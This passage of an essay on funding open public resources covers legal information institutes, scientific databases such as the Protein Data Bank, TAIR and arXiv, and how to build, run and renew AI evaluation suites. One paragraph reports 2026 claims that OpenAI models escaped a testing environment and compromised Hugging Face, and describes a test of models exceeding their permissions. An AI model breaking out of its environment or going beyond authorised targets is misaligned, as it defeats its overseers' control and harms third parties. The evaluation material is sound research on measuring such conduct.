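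I don't think generosity explains the difference. A British solicitor who gives £100 to BAILII knows that her gift will hardly affect whether the site survives, and that she could read it for free without giving. A Canadian lawyer who pays C$50 knows that every other lawyer is paying too.

### What a study of eleven institutes found

Institutes in poorer countries have had a harder time with funding. From 2009 to 2011, researchers in Canada, India and southern Africa examined what keeps such projects going, in a study called "Free Access to Law – Is it Here to Stay?" Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Open Society Institute paid for the study, which covered seven African countries, including Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali, Niger and Uganda, and four places in Asia: Hong Kong, India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

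The researchers wrote down their hypothesis before the fieldwork, and then local researchers interviewed the people who ran and used each service. They expected to find a "sustainability chain" with five links, as Lexum and its partners explain in the project's handbook:

1. Somebody has a reason to offer a service that does not exist yet.
2. The project has the staff, skills, technology and money to provide it.
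3. Outside conditions are favourable, such as internet access and a government willing to release the law.
4. The service produces good results for its users.
5. Somebody who sees those results puts in more money or effort, and the cycle starts again.

They concluded that the chain was close to what they found, except for the third link, outside conditions. They had treated these conditions as one link among five, but in the first turn of the cycle they mattered perhaps more than anything else. A project with a good idea and capable staff could still fail if it had nothing to publish. In Niger the courts had no internet connection, so an editor carried a hard drive from court to court to copy judgments. Kenya's law reporting council had to post collection agents at every High Court station. In Uganda the Chief Justice's support had been essential, and people noticed the difference when he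 left.

The study has some weaknesses. Lawyers were often too busy to talk, so the researchers could not always interview the range of people they wanted. Lexum and the Southern African Legal Information Institute (SAFLII) helped design the study, although both belonged to the movement it examined and SAFLII was one of its subjects. With eleven cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of one link from that of another. The study is better evidence of how institutes get into trouble than of how likely they are to do so.

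The last link in the handbook's chain is that when users benefit, people take note and reinvest. That link looks weaker to me than the handbook allows. In Indonesia, a free site called Legalitas did so well that the government took an interest and launched a duplicate, which badly hurt the site's popularity. BAILII has many satisfied users but too few donors. CanLII fits the handbook's account, but its law societies had a way to collect from everyone who benefited. Good results seem to persuade people that a service deserves money without settling which of them should pay.

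In 2010, while the study was under way, SAFLII ran so short of funds that four senior staff left. The remaining staff had all started as interns with no background in electronic legal publishing, and only one had held a job before. With part-time help from an experienced law librarian, they kept up the core work of publishing for a year, until a new manager arrived in February 2011. According to the handbook, they managed this because SAFLII trained its interns closely and wrote down its procedures. In Mali, a single intern had started the service, and it ended when the internship did.

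A levy on lawyers would not have saved these projects. The bar associations of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had fewer than 500 members in total, so a levy of C$50 per member would have raised less than C$25,000 a year for all three countries.

AI evaluation is in a similar position. Suppose that 500 auditors eventually register in California and that a shared evaluation suite costs $2 million a year to maintain. Each auditor would have to pay $4,000 a year. They might agree if the suite saved them from writing their own tests, but $4,000 is far more than C$50. A levy on AI companies could raise more from fewer payers, although the evaluators would then depend on the companies they test.

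### Telling a durable budget from a fragile one

The handbook advises institutes to combine several sources of income, because any of them may end. This is sound advice for a project that depends on one development grant, but the number of funders alone is a poor guide to how secure an institute is. CanLII gets its operating budget from one body and is the most secure of the three large institutes, while AustLII had well over a hundred contributors in 2024 and still depended heavily on one of them.

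It is more useful to calculate how much funding would remain without the largest contributor. Without the Attorney-General's Department, AustLII's contributions for 2024 would have been A$1.27 million. A funder can ask the director which staff and services would be cut in that case, and should worry if nobody has worked it out. CanLII would have no funding left without the Federation, so a funder should ask how likely the Federation is to withdraw. The Federation founded and owns CanLII, and if it withdrew, its members' lawyers would lose a tool that most of them use.

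A funder can also ask how much of an institution's income for the coming year is already promised. CanLII knows in advance what it will receive, whereas BAILII's chairman was receiving bi-weekly financial reports in 2025 to see whether the money would last. BAILII's appeal asks institutional donors to commit for a period such as three years. A funder who wants to help a fragile institution can do more with that kind of commitment than with a larger gift that may not be repeated.

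BAILII's reserves of £88,620 would have covered a little over five months of its 2024 costs, against a target of nine. But it had set aside £36,065 of this for redundancy payments, and the remaining £52,555 would have covered just over three months. The Law Society of British Columbia also expected to hold only three months' expenses in reserve at the end of 2026, but it can charge every lawyer in the province a fee.

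Budgets can also leave out costs that someone will eventually have to pay. BAILII's £225,000 budget excludes new hardware. The University of London provides BAILII with offices, server space and a network, and the University of Technology Sydney houses AustLII. If a host withdrew, the institute would have to pay for things that had hardly appeared in its accounts. A funder should ask to see the agreement with the host and check how much notice the host must give before withdrawing.

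Finally, BAILII's costs rose by only 2% in a year when it served 48 million extra page views, but an evaluator has to pay for more computing each time it tests another model. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's costs, which work out at roughly $4,400 a model, three more models would add about $13,000 in computing alone. An institution that offers to test every new model for free needs an income that grows with the number of models, or a rule for deciding which ones to leave out.

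## Keeping scientific datasets alive after the first grant

Lawyers pay for legal databases, directly or through a levy, because they need them to earn a living. Most scientific datasets begin with a research grant, and many of their users depend on grants too. When the first grant ends, the operator (the body responsible for running and maintaining the resource) must find someone to pay for maintenance.

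Reiser, Berardini and colleagues (2016) complain in *Sustainable funding for biocuration* that research funders choose projects mainly for their novelty, so an established database has to compete with new ideas every three to five years. They cite a check on 326 biological databases from a 1997 catalogue, which found 62.3% of them dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to be funded by a host institution or directly by a government, while the dead and dying ones had relied more on grants. Steady funding may not fully explain their survival, since good databases probably find steady funders more easily.

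In 2017 the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, published *Business Models for Sustainable Research Data Repositories*, a study of the income and costs of 48 archives. The archives got money from governments, host institutions, depositors, users and the sale of services, and no single model suited them all. The study predates the cancelled grants and other trouble of 2025, described below. Later efforts have focused more on particular databases. The Global Biodata Coalition, a forum of research funders, has listed the biological databases it considers critical to research worldwide. In 2023 the non-profit Invest in Open Infrastructure began helping arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, to plan its finances.

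| Dataset | Yearly cost | Who pays | Users | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank (US centre) | About $9.9 million | Five US federal funding bodies | Many millions | Nothing yet, but one payer faces large cuts | Funding rose by 44% |
| CVE list of software flaws | No yearly figure; $57.8 million over the whole contract | One US agency | Security teams worldwide | The contract came within hours of lapsing | A longer-term arrangement, plus a foundation offering to take over |
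| ICPSR (social science data) | $27.3 million in 2024 | Project sponsors and 823 member institutions | 632,500 on the website in a year | Federal agencies cancelled grants | Higher fees and a proposal for larger reserves |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | $6.7 million in 2025 | Foundations, federal agencies, its host and over 270 organisations | Over 5 million a month | Its host could no longer cover the deficits | Independence in July 2026 |
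| Papers with Code (AI results) | Not published | Meta | AI researchers | Meta closed it in 2025 | Others saved or replaced parts of it |
| Caselaw Access Project (US judgments) | A one-off scanning cost | A legal research company | Anyone, with limits on bulk use | Bulk use stayed restricted for years | The restrictions ended in 2024 |
| TAIR (plant genes) | About $860,000 in 2015, judging by its income | Universities, governments and companies | Over 40,000 registered | Its only large grant ended in 2013 | Subscriptions from 2014 |

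### Public money from several agencies, or from one

The Protein Data Bank holds the three-dimensional shapes of more than 230,000 proteins and other large molecules. Over 60,000 scientists have contributed their results for free, and specialists check each structure before adding it. According to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*, the American government has funded the archive continuously for more than five decades. The latest awards to its US centre, which Rutgers University houses, total $49.4 million through 2028. The centre received $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023. If the new money also covers five years, the yearly budgets are:

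34.3 ÷ 5 = $6.9 million

49.4 ÷ 5 = $9.9 million

Users download about 10 million files a day, so the new budget comes to roughly a quarter of a cent per download, not counting what partner centres abroad spend.

The Protein Data Bank is easy to defend today. Scientists have published over a million papers that draw on it, and Google DeepMind used its contents to train AlphaFold2, the protein-prediction system behind half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But in 1971 the archive held seven structures, and its first funders had to pay for it without any such evidence. Founders of an evaluation suite will also have to seek funding before they can show that people use it.

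Charging would also do unusual damage here. RCSB PDB's *Enabling Breakthroughs in Scientific and Biomedical Research and Education* reports that more than 500 other biological data resources use the archive. If each needed a licence, and permission to pass the data on to its own users, the cost would spread far beyond the archive's direct users.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and three parts of the National Institutes of Health fund the US centre. This protects it if one of them changes its priorities, but protects it less against a general cut, because Congress funds all five. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that the Trump administration asked for 56.9% less for the NSF in 2026. According to an April 2026 *Nature* headline collected in UC Irvine's *Fed Update*, lawmakers rejected the administration's "massive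 cuts", though a draft bill would still shrink the NSF by 20%. An institution needs a funder in another country to protect it from one country's politics.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list had only one funder. It gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number, so that software makers, security scanner vendors and hospital technicians can tell they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list under contract to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

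On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that funding for the CVE database of security flaws would lapse the next day. MITRE would then have stopped adding new flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Old entries would have remained useful, but defenders would have had no common names for new flaws. CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports.

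CISA could extend the program without a new contract because the existing $57.8 million agreement already included an option to continue until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. CISA could have used that option weeks earlier and avoided the alarm. An operator with a single government contract should therefore negotiate a date, perhaps six months before expiry, by which the agency must say whether it will renew.

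Some members of the CVE list's board had been planning for over a year to move it to a non-profit foundation. That Wednesday they launched the CVE Foundation, to take over if MITRE's money ran out. The foundation called its launch a step towards removing "a single point of failure", Security Magazine reports. European groups had also recently set up a vulnerability database with its own numbers alongside the CVE ones, according to TechSpot. Backups are reassuring, but several numbering systems could bring back the confusion the list was created to end.

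The government has since made the programme's position more secure. In January 2026 officials told the board there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into law through the yearly defence bill. By August officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Their concern also applies to AI evaluation, because a law that names particular tests could oblige an institution to keep running them after every model can pass them. A law can safely specify who funds the institution and let the institution choose the tests.

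### Membership covers less than it seems to

ICPSR, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, keeps surveys and other social science data at the University of Michigan. Universities pay to join, and their researchers get privileged access to its data and tools. This arrangement looks like a good model for an evaluation institute with a few hundred institutional users.

But members pay for only a small part of it. ICPSR's annual report for the 2024 financial year gives membership income as $4.7 million, or 17% of the total. Project funding from outside sponsors brought in $20 million, or 73%.

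Those sponsors can end funding abruptly. In the months before June 2025, the NSF, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal agency for museums and libraries all terminated grants. ICPSR's *Council Minutes June 18, 2025* (2025) show why this did not become a crisis. The archive had more than 160 sponsored projects and $10 million in reserves, enough for four months at its total budget of about $30 million. It still expected to finish the year with a surplus of about $1.6 million, and its director suggested aiming for $15 million in reserves.

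Membership income is smaller but steadier. ICPSR had 823 members in mid-2024 and 824 a year later. Sweden plans to end its national membership because of budget cuts, and the council raised fees by 3% for the 2027 financial year. The threat to public data also brought in new money. ICPSR's staff downloaded more than 1,500 federal datasets that they thought the government might delete, and appeals connected with this work attracted more individual donations in six months than ever before. People apparently donate to prevent a loss they can foresee, but operators can't base their yearly budgets on such threats.

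arXiv has members too, but it lets everyone read and post papers for free, so they are really donors. Its page on *Funding Support* set membership at $1,000 and up, with suggested contributions of $10,000 to $200,000 for companies. Members may serve in its governance, but they can't read anything that others can't.

We can compare what the two archives raise from each member, using arXiv's figures for 2023 and ICPSR's for 2024:

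arXiv: $741,846 ÷ 278 members = about $2,700

ICPSR: $4.7 million ÷ 823 members = about $5,700

ICPSR has about three times as many members as arXiv and gets about twice as much money from each, although arXiv has far more users. Excluding non-members probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because ICPSR also offers its members services that arXiv doesn't.

arXiv's costs have meanwhile doubled, from $3.4 million in the year to June 2023, as its *FY24 Budget External* records, to $6.7 million two years later. Scientists sent it more than 30,000 papers in March 2026, ten times the monthly number in 2001. Science reports that its managers also have to deal with "AI slop", poor or fraudulent papers written entirely by AI. In the year to June 2025, gifts and membership together covered a quarter of the costs. More than half of the revenue was sponsored funding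 for particular purposes, such as rewriting arXiv's old software and moving it to rented servers. Price (2025) reports another $7 million from NASA and the foundation Schmidt Sciences to finish that move and to explore personalised ways of finding papers.

Cornell University, arXiv's host since 2001, covered a deficit of $297,000 in 2025 and provided $819,000 worth of services and facilities. Then Cornell's own budget tightened, and the dean responsible for arXiv told Physics Today (2026), "We're just not going to have the funding to do that going forward." He also thought that some foreign donors disliked sending cheques to an American university and hoping the money would reach arXiv.

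When arXiv became an independent non-profit on July 1, 2026, it had raised enough to cover its expected needs for three years, and the Simons Foundation, a supporter since 2011, had committed to at least five years of support. Most datasets never reach such a good position, but arXiv still depends on funding from a few foundations. Membership fees spread a modest share of the cost across many universities. A founder who expects membership fees to cover all costs should first find an archive of similar size where they do.

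### Companies as owners and temporary payers

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and recorded which model had the best score on each test. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in 2019. In July 2025 Meta closed it and sent visitors to GitHub, a site for sharing software. Researchers had contributed many of the entries, but they had no contract obliging Meta to keep the site running or to give notice.

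The site had published its data under an open licence, so people could save copies. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, introduced a partial replacement. An open licence is an easy way to protect existing data against an owner who loses interest, but somebody still has to pay people to add new models' scores after the site closes.

Harvard's law library made a more careful bargain with Ravel Law, a start-up that sold legal research tools. The library wanted to put about 40 million pages of American court decisions online but could not easily afford to scan them. Under an agreement announced in 2015, Ravel paid for the scanning, and Harvard restricted bulk copying for eight years to protect Ravel's commercial use of the collection. Ordinary readers could open cases for free but download only 500 a day, and scholars could apply for more. The restrictions did not apply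 to states that published their new decisions online in an open, official form, which gave other states a reason to do the same.

LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017, but the agreement remained in force, and Harvard released the whole collection in 2024. The bargain worked because scanning was a one-off cost and court judgments are still worth reading after eight years. Test tasks for AI models would be worth very little after that long. A company might reasonably pay to build a test suite's software in return for a few months' head start, but under the same deal for the tasks, the public would get them only after the company had finished with them.

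### TAIR before and after subscriptions

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) covers thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory species. Its curators read new papers and record what scientists have learned about each gene. The NSF paid for almost all of this work from 1999. In 2009 TAIR's staff learned that the NSF would cut their grant by a quarter each year and end it in 2013.

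The NSF then helped pay for a new website, Araport, to bring together plant data from many independent projects. Araport took its curated gene summaries mainly from TAIR. The NSF was therefore funding a new way to display information while withdrawing support from the people who produced it. Evaluators may face the same problem, since a new leaderboard is easier to present as innovation than another year of replacing worn-out test tasks.

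TAIR's four remaining staff founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and looked for another source of income. They had tried asking companies for voluntary sponsorship and concluded that it would always bring in less than a compulsory fee, while rewarding free riders. Some archives charge scientists to submit data, but TAIR's own curators entered most of its data, so the remaining option was to charge readers.

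TAIR set each university's price by estimating its share of all visits and applying that share to the income TAIR needed, then gave discounts to large buyers. For example, a university responsible for 0.5% of the visits would pay about $4,300 towards a budget of $860,000, before any discount. Subscribers see new data at once. Everyone else can read a few pages of it a month and gets the rest free after a year. Students on courses that use TAIR don't pay, and neither do readers in the poorest countries.

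Within a year of the first subscriptions, TAIR was earning $860,000 a year from them, close to its annual budget in 1999. By October 2015 its subscribers included China, Switzerland, 146 universities and other non-profit institutions, and ten companies. Ninety-eight percent of the institutions due to renew had done so.

What did this cost in access? Reiser and colleagues compared several weeks of autumn 2013, when TAIR was free, with the same season in 2015. The number of sessions (visits to the site) fell from 401,471 to 392,242:

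(401,471 − 392,242) ÷ 401,471 = 2.3%

The number of pages viewed rose. Few people would refuse to trade 2.3% of visits for a working budget.

The true loss was probably larger. *Leading plant database goes subscription* (2013) says that TAIR's use was still climbing just before the change. If sessions would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, they would have reached about 442,600 in autumn 2015, making the shortfall 11%. Session counts also don't identify who stopped coming, so a well-funded laboratory may have visited more often while a small college gave up.

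TAIR's own figures suggest where to look. Before introducing subscriptions, it sorted 685 institutions into four tiers by how much they used the site. Dividing the later subscribers by the number in each tier gives:

| Tier | Institutions in 2012–13 | Subscribers in October 2015 | Share subscribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (heaviest use) | 57 | 26 | 46% |
| 2 | 63 | 35 | 56% |
| 3 | 109 | 39 | 36% |
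| 4 (lightest use) | 456 | 46 | 10% |

These shares are too low, because national and consortium subscriptions covered many universities that do not appear as separate subscribers. Even so, the light users were much less likely to pay. Some would have been content with the free pages. Others may have needed TAIR badly for one project but been unable to persuade a library to pay. TAIR staff wrote the study while preparing to sell the same service to other databases, so an outsider's account of the people who left would be useful.

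The longer record is encouraging. *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) reports that TAIR had over a million page views a month in 2013 and over three million in 2023. According to its funding page, TAIR still requires subscriptions, but individuals without one can now buy units of use as needed. Free access with a secure budget would have served scientists better, but nobody offered it. If TAIR had stayed free and lost its curators, the database would have been open to everyone but increasingly out of date.

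An AI evaluation institution should not copy TAIR's one-year delay for non-subscribers. A finding about a plant gene is nearly as useful a year later, so they lose little by waiting. Safety results go out of date much sooner, so a delay would give people more reason to subscribe but do more harm to those who couldn't. The institution should publish results that concern public safety immediately and charge for something else, such as advice on running the tests or a customised report. The Japanese gene database KEGG similarly lets academics browse for free but charges them for bulk downloads.

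### How to choose a method

An operator can compare charging for access with staying open before committing to either. To do so, it needs estimates of how many organisations use the resource, what they can afford and what it would cost to keep non-payers out.

1. **Work out the yearly cost of staying current.** Leave out one-off building work, which a project grant or a temporary deal with a company can cover. Suppose an archive of AI test records costs $600,000 a year to maintain.

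2. **Divide the cost by the number of organisations that use it.** With 400 users, the archive would need $1,500 from each. If the answer is more than a typical user could pay without special approval, fees will cover only part of the budget.

3. **Estimate what a compulsory fee would raise.** Not everyone will subscribe, and the operator has to pay for accounts, licences and invoices. If a quarter of the users pay $4,000 each and collecting the money costs $100,000, the archive keeps $300,000.

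4. **Estimate what it could raise while staying open.** If a tenth of the users volunteer $2,500 each, it receives $100,000.

5. **Put a price on exclusion.** In this example, charging raises $200,000 more but shuts out 300 organisations, which is about $670 for each one excluded. A public funder who believes that access is worth more than that to the average excluded user should pay the $200,000 and keep the archive open.

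The estimates in steps 3 and 4 will be poor for a new resource. Reiser and colleagues attribute TAIR's success partly to its large, established readership and lack of a close substitute, and they warn that fees could stop a young database from growing. A new archive should therefore begin with a grant and record which organisations use it, as TAIR had done for years before it set its prices.

The arithmetic then points to one of these methods:

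- **Many users who can pay, and little harm from excluding the rest:** charge subscriptions, with free access for poor countries, students and occasional readers.
- **Many users who can pay, but serious harm from excluding anyone:** ask institutions for voluntary membership and expect foundations or governments to provide most of the money.
- **Users everywhere, including other databases that pass the material on:** seek long-term public funding from several agencies, preferably in more than one country.
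- **Few users, or users with little money:** give the data to a larger archive that already has a budget. Reiser and colleagues recommend this for some databases that have lost their grants, because a small resource can cost more to run as a separate organisation than its users could ever contribute.

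## Building and renewing a shared evaluation suite

An evaluation suite becomes less useful over time even if its staff maintain it, whereas a plant database stays useful as long as its curators keep adding to it. Before testing the first model, the suite's founders should plan how to replace its test tasks (or items).

### Choosing what to measure

A suite is easiest to design when it answers a question somebody already has. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes reports in 2026 that OpenAI's models had escaped from a testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. OpenAI then wrote a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that GPT-6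 Astra never did.

Other suites test a general ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of small games without instructions, in which the model has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. To test how well AI learns something new, the designers left out words, numbers and anything else a model might recognise from its training.

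The choice of what to test can favour one company before anyone has written an item. Esposito and Zhang point out that a suite's producer can flatter a developer without tampering with scores, by including the abilities at which that developer's models do well and retiring the tests they fail. Before testing any model, an operator can make this harder by publishing a list of what the suite covers and leaves out, with reasons.

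### Writing and checking the items

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. A developer described each game, colleagues reviewed the idea, and the developer built a prototype for the team to try. Programs then pressed buttons at random for up to a million moves to check that no level past the introductory one could be finished by luck. The studio also checked for games that looked different but were essentially the same. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

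Ten members of the public then tried each game. A game was kept only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw the game. Otherwise, the developers watched recordings to find where people got stuck, then reworked it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the testers' pay, which was $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. For one game, ten testers cost:

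10 × ($115 ÷ 9) = $128

Bonuses could add up to $50, which is cheap because people without specialist training could do the checking. But a question about drug interactions needs one pharmacist to write it and another to answer it without seeing the first one's answer. If they disagree, the question is probably ambiguous and somebody has to rewrite or discard it.

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI publicly offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 expert questions submitted to a suite called Humanity's Last Exam, and $500 for each of the next 500.

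### Publishing some items and holding out the rest

Contamination happens when test items enter a model's training data. It is often accidental, since developers collect text from the web, where suites are published. A contaminated model may correctly answer a question it could not have worked out.

Secrecy prevents simple copying, but a developer can still train on imitations. A model generates tasks in the same format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the next model on the correct ones. After training on millions of these, little in the secret tasks is new to the model. The ARC Prize team believes this happened to its first two suites, intentionally or not. Those suites used puzzles made of coloured squares, which the software sent to models as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt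 had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model was evidently very familiar with the format, but this doesn't prove that it had been trained on the secret puzzles.

ARC Prize responded by making the held-out games different in kind from the published ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 held-out games. ARC Prize uses 55 of the held-out games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games have to pass through the companies' computers. It guards the other 55 more tightly and uses them for its competition.

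The public games are also easier, so a model that does better on them has not necessarily trained on them. An operator that wants to detect contamination should write two batches of equal difficulty at the same time, publish one and keep the other secret. If a model released a year later scores 85% on the published batch and 70% on the secret one, contamination is a likely reason for the gap.

ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a NIST programme, known as AITE, that tests AI models on unpublished data. Researchers who own such data can contribute it along with a task, and NIST measures leading models on it for them. Developers can volunteer models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST publishes the results. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

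This is a clever way to obtain items, because the researchers who supply the tasks receive measurements they would otherwise have to make themselves. But the suite covers only the subjects the data owners work on, and a developer with a weak model can choose not to take part. According to PYMNTS, NIST itself warned that results on so few datasets may not predict how a model performs elsewhere.

Keeping items secret from the public is not enough if a developer holds a copy. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems commissioned from mathematicians. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians said nobody had told them about OpenAI's involvement.

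Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was keeping a separate set for checking. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had downloaded the problems only after finalizing o3's training data.

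Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't, and a held-out set is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. An evaluation institution that accepts a developer's money should have a contract that covers the funding, who owns the items and the ban on training on them, and that it can show to contributors on the first day.

### Running the tests

A founder rarely needs to write the software that runs a suite. EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as a group of volunteers, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that sends standard tests to a model and scores the replies. A research centre at Stanford publishes HELM, which runs many tests under the same conditions and reports measures such as bias and speed alongside accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute offers Inspect for free, and it can also test agents that use tools. An operator can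 load its own secret test items into software like this and use what it saves to write more items.

Whoever runs the suite still has to choose the settings, which can affect scores as much as the choice of model. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation ran every company's model with the same simple software. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that this software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

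According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable because customers use the model with those settings, and the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

Software can also help a model too much. ARC Prize hired researchers to build helper programs using three of the public games. With one of these programs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the program. The software evidently included advice about a particular kind of puzzle, and the higher score measured that advice.

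An operator can avoid both problems by allowing any feature that a developer offers to all its customers and refusing software written for the test. It should also run every model on one common setup. ARC Prize now publishes two scores for this reason, and the choice of setup can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's features.

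### Scoring, and saying how sure the score is

A score is hard to interpret without the rule behind it. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 20 moves where the human took 10 gets:

(10 ÷ 20)² = 25%

A model that takes 100 moves to finish the level gets 1%, so a score below 1% does not mean that a model failed at 99% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

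Scoring errors can also look like differences between models. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes one case from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely available models. In February 2025, the company found that its software had been marking some correct mathematical answers wrong because of their formatting. When it rescored 3,751 submissions, the average score on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. An operator should keep every reply so that it can correct such errors by rescoring, and should have people mark a sample by hand before it publishes anything.

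Even a correct score depends on which items happened to be in the suite. When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by comparing them item by item. In the earlier example of 500 questions about drug doses, the old model failed 40 and the new one failed 30. If the two models' replies were unrelated, this improvement of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

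Suppose, though, that 28 questions defeated both models. Then 12 defeated only the old model and 2 defeated only the new one. Just those 14 questions tell the models apart, and the standard error of the difference is:

√(14 − 10² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.7 percentage points

The improvement is now nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The evaluator needed only a record of which questions each model failed, not additional questions.

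Error estimates matter most for small suites. ARC Prize tests companies' models on a set of 55 games. For a model that averages 62.7%, the standard error from the choice of games could be as high as 6.5 points, if the model scored 100% on some games and zero on the rest. A five-point lead on such a suite means little until someone has compared the models game by game. An agent's score may also change when it repeats a task, so the operator should repeat some runs and report the spread.

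### Replacing items and retiring the suite

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) lists two well-known examples: MMLU, a general knowledge test on which scores have passed 91%, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which they have passed 94%. At that level, the remaining failures may come as much from errors in the answer key as from the models.

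ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast this can happen:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four tested | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

By the time the foundation published *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), some time before the suite's launch, it had already focused on the suite for six months. The suite therefore took longer to build than a model took to reach 99.9% on the adapted setup. The test still distinguishes between models on the standard setup, where Faisal reports scores as far apart as 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

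Earlier suites in the series lasted longer. ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and was effectively saturated by December 2026, when four competing teams had scored above 85%. The previous year's winner had scored 24%. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. At this rate of progress, a founder can no longer expect a difficult suite to last three years.

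Replacing test items works best on a regular schedule. Each quarter, the operator can add new items, run the latest models on old and new items together so that scores remain comparable, and then withdraw and publish any items that every leading model passes.

The suite should still keep some of the easy safety questions. Questions that every model passes are useless for ranking models, but they can show if next year's model starts recommending a fatal dose. Because they serve a different purpose, they should have their own report.

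Hugging Face launched, renewed and retired its leaderboard in two years. Starting in 2023, the company ran EleutherAI's harness on models that other people submitted. The leaderboard drew more than 2 million visitors in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, but by then the tests had become too easy. Clémentine Fourrier, one of its maintainers, and her colleagues relaunched it with harder tests in June 2024, and the company retired it in March 2025. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

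A Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, announced the leaderboard's end and recommended several specialised leaderboards. He thought it more sustainable to "share the load" than to rely on one company to evaluate everything. A user who had submitted models replied angrily that the leaderboard had only needed new tests every few months, and that large models could have moved to a paid version. He said that without it, small developers had nowhere to compare their work with others'.

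Hugging Face's next system, which started in February 2026, lets each test's owner host a leaderboard and collects scores that model owners and other users report. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that every submission leaves a public, versioned record, and a badge marks results that others can reproduce. In the same month, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched a common format for results that had been scattered over papers, blog posts and log files. Both projects make results easier to find and compare, but neither pays anyone to test a small team's model, the service that the angry user had lost.

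### Who maintains the suites and who pays

| Suite or tool | Who maintains it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI and outside programmers | Donors, and contributors who work for free |
| HELM | A research centre at Stanford | The university and research sponsors |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | The British government |
| AILuminate (safety tests) | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Member companies, including AI developers |
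| AITE | NIST | The US government, with data owners supplying tasks |
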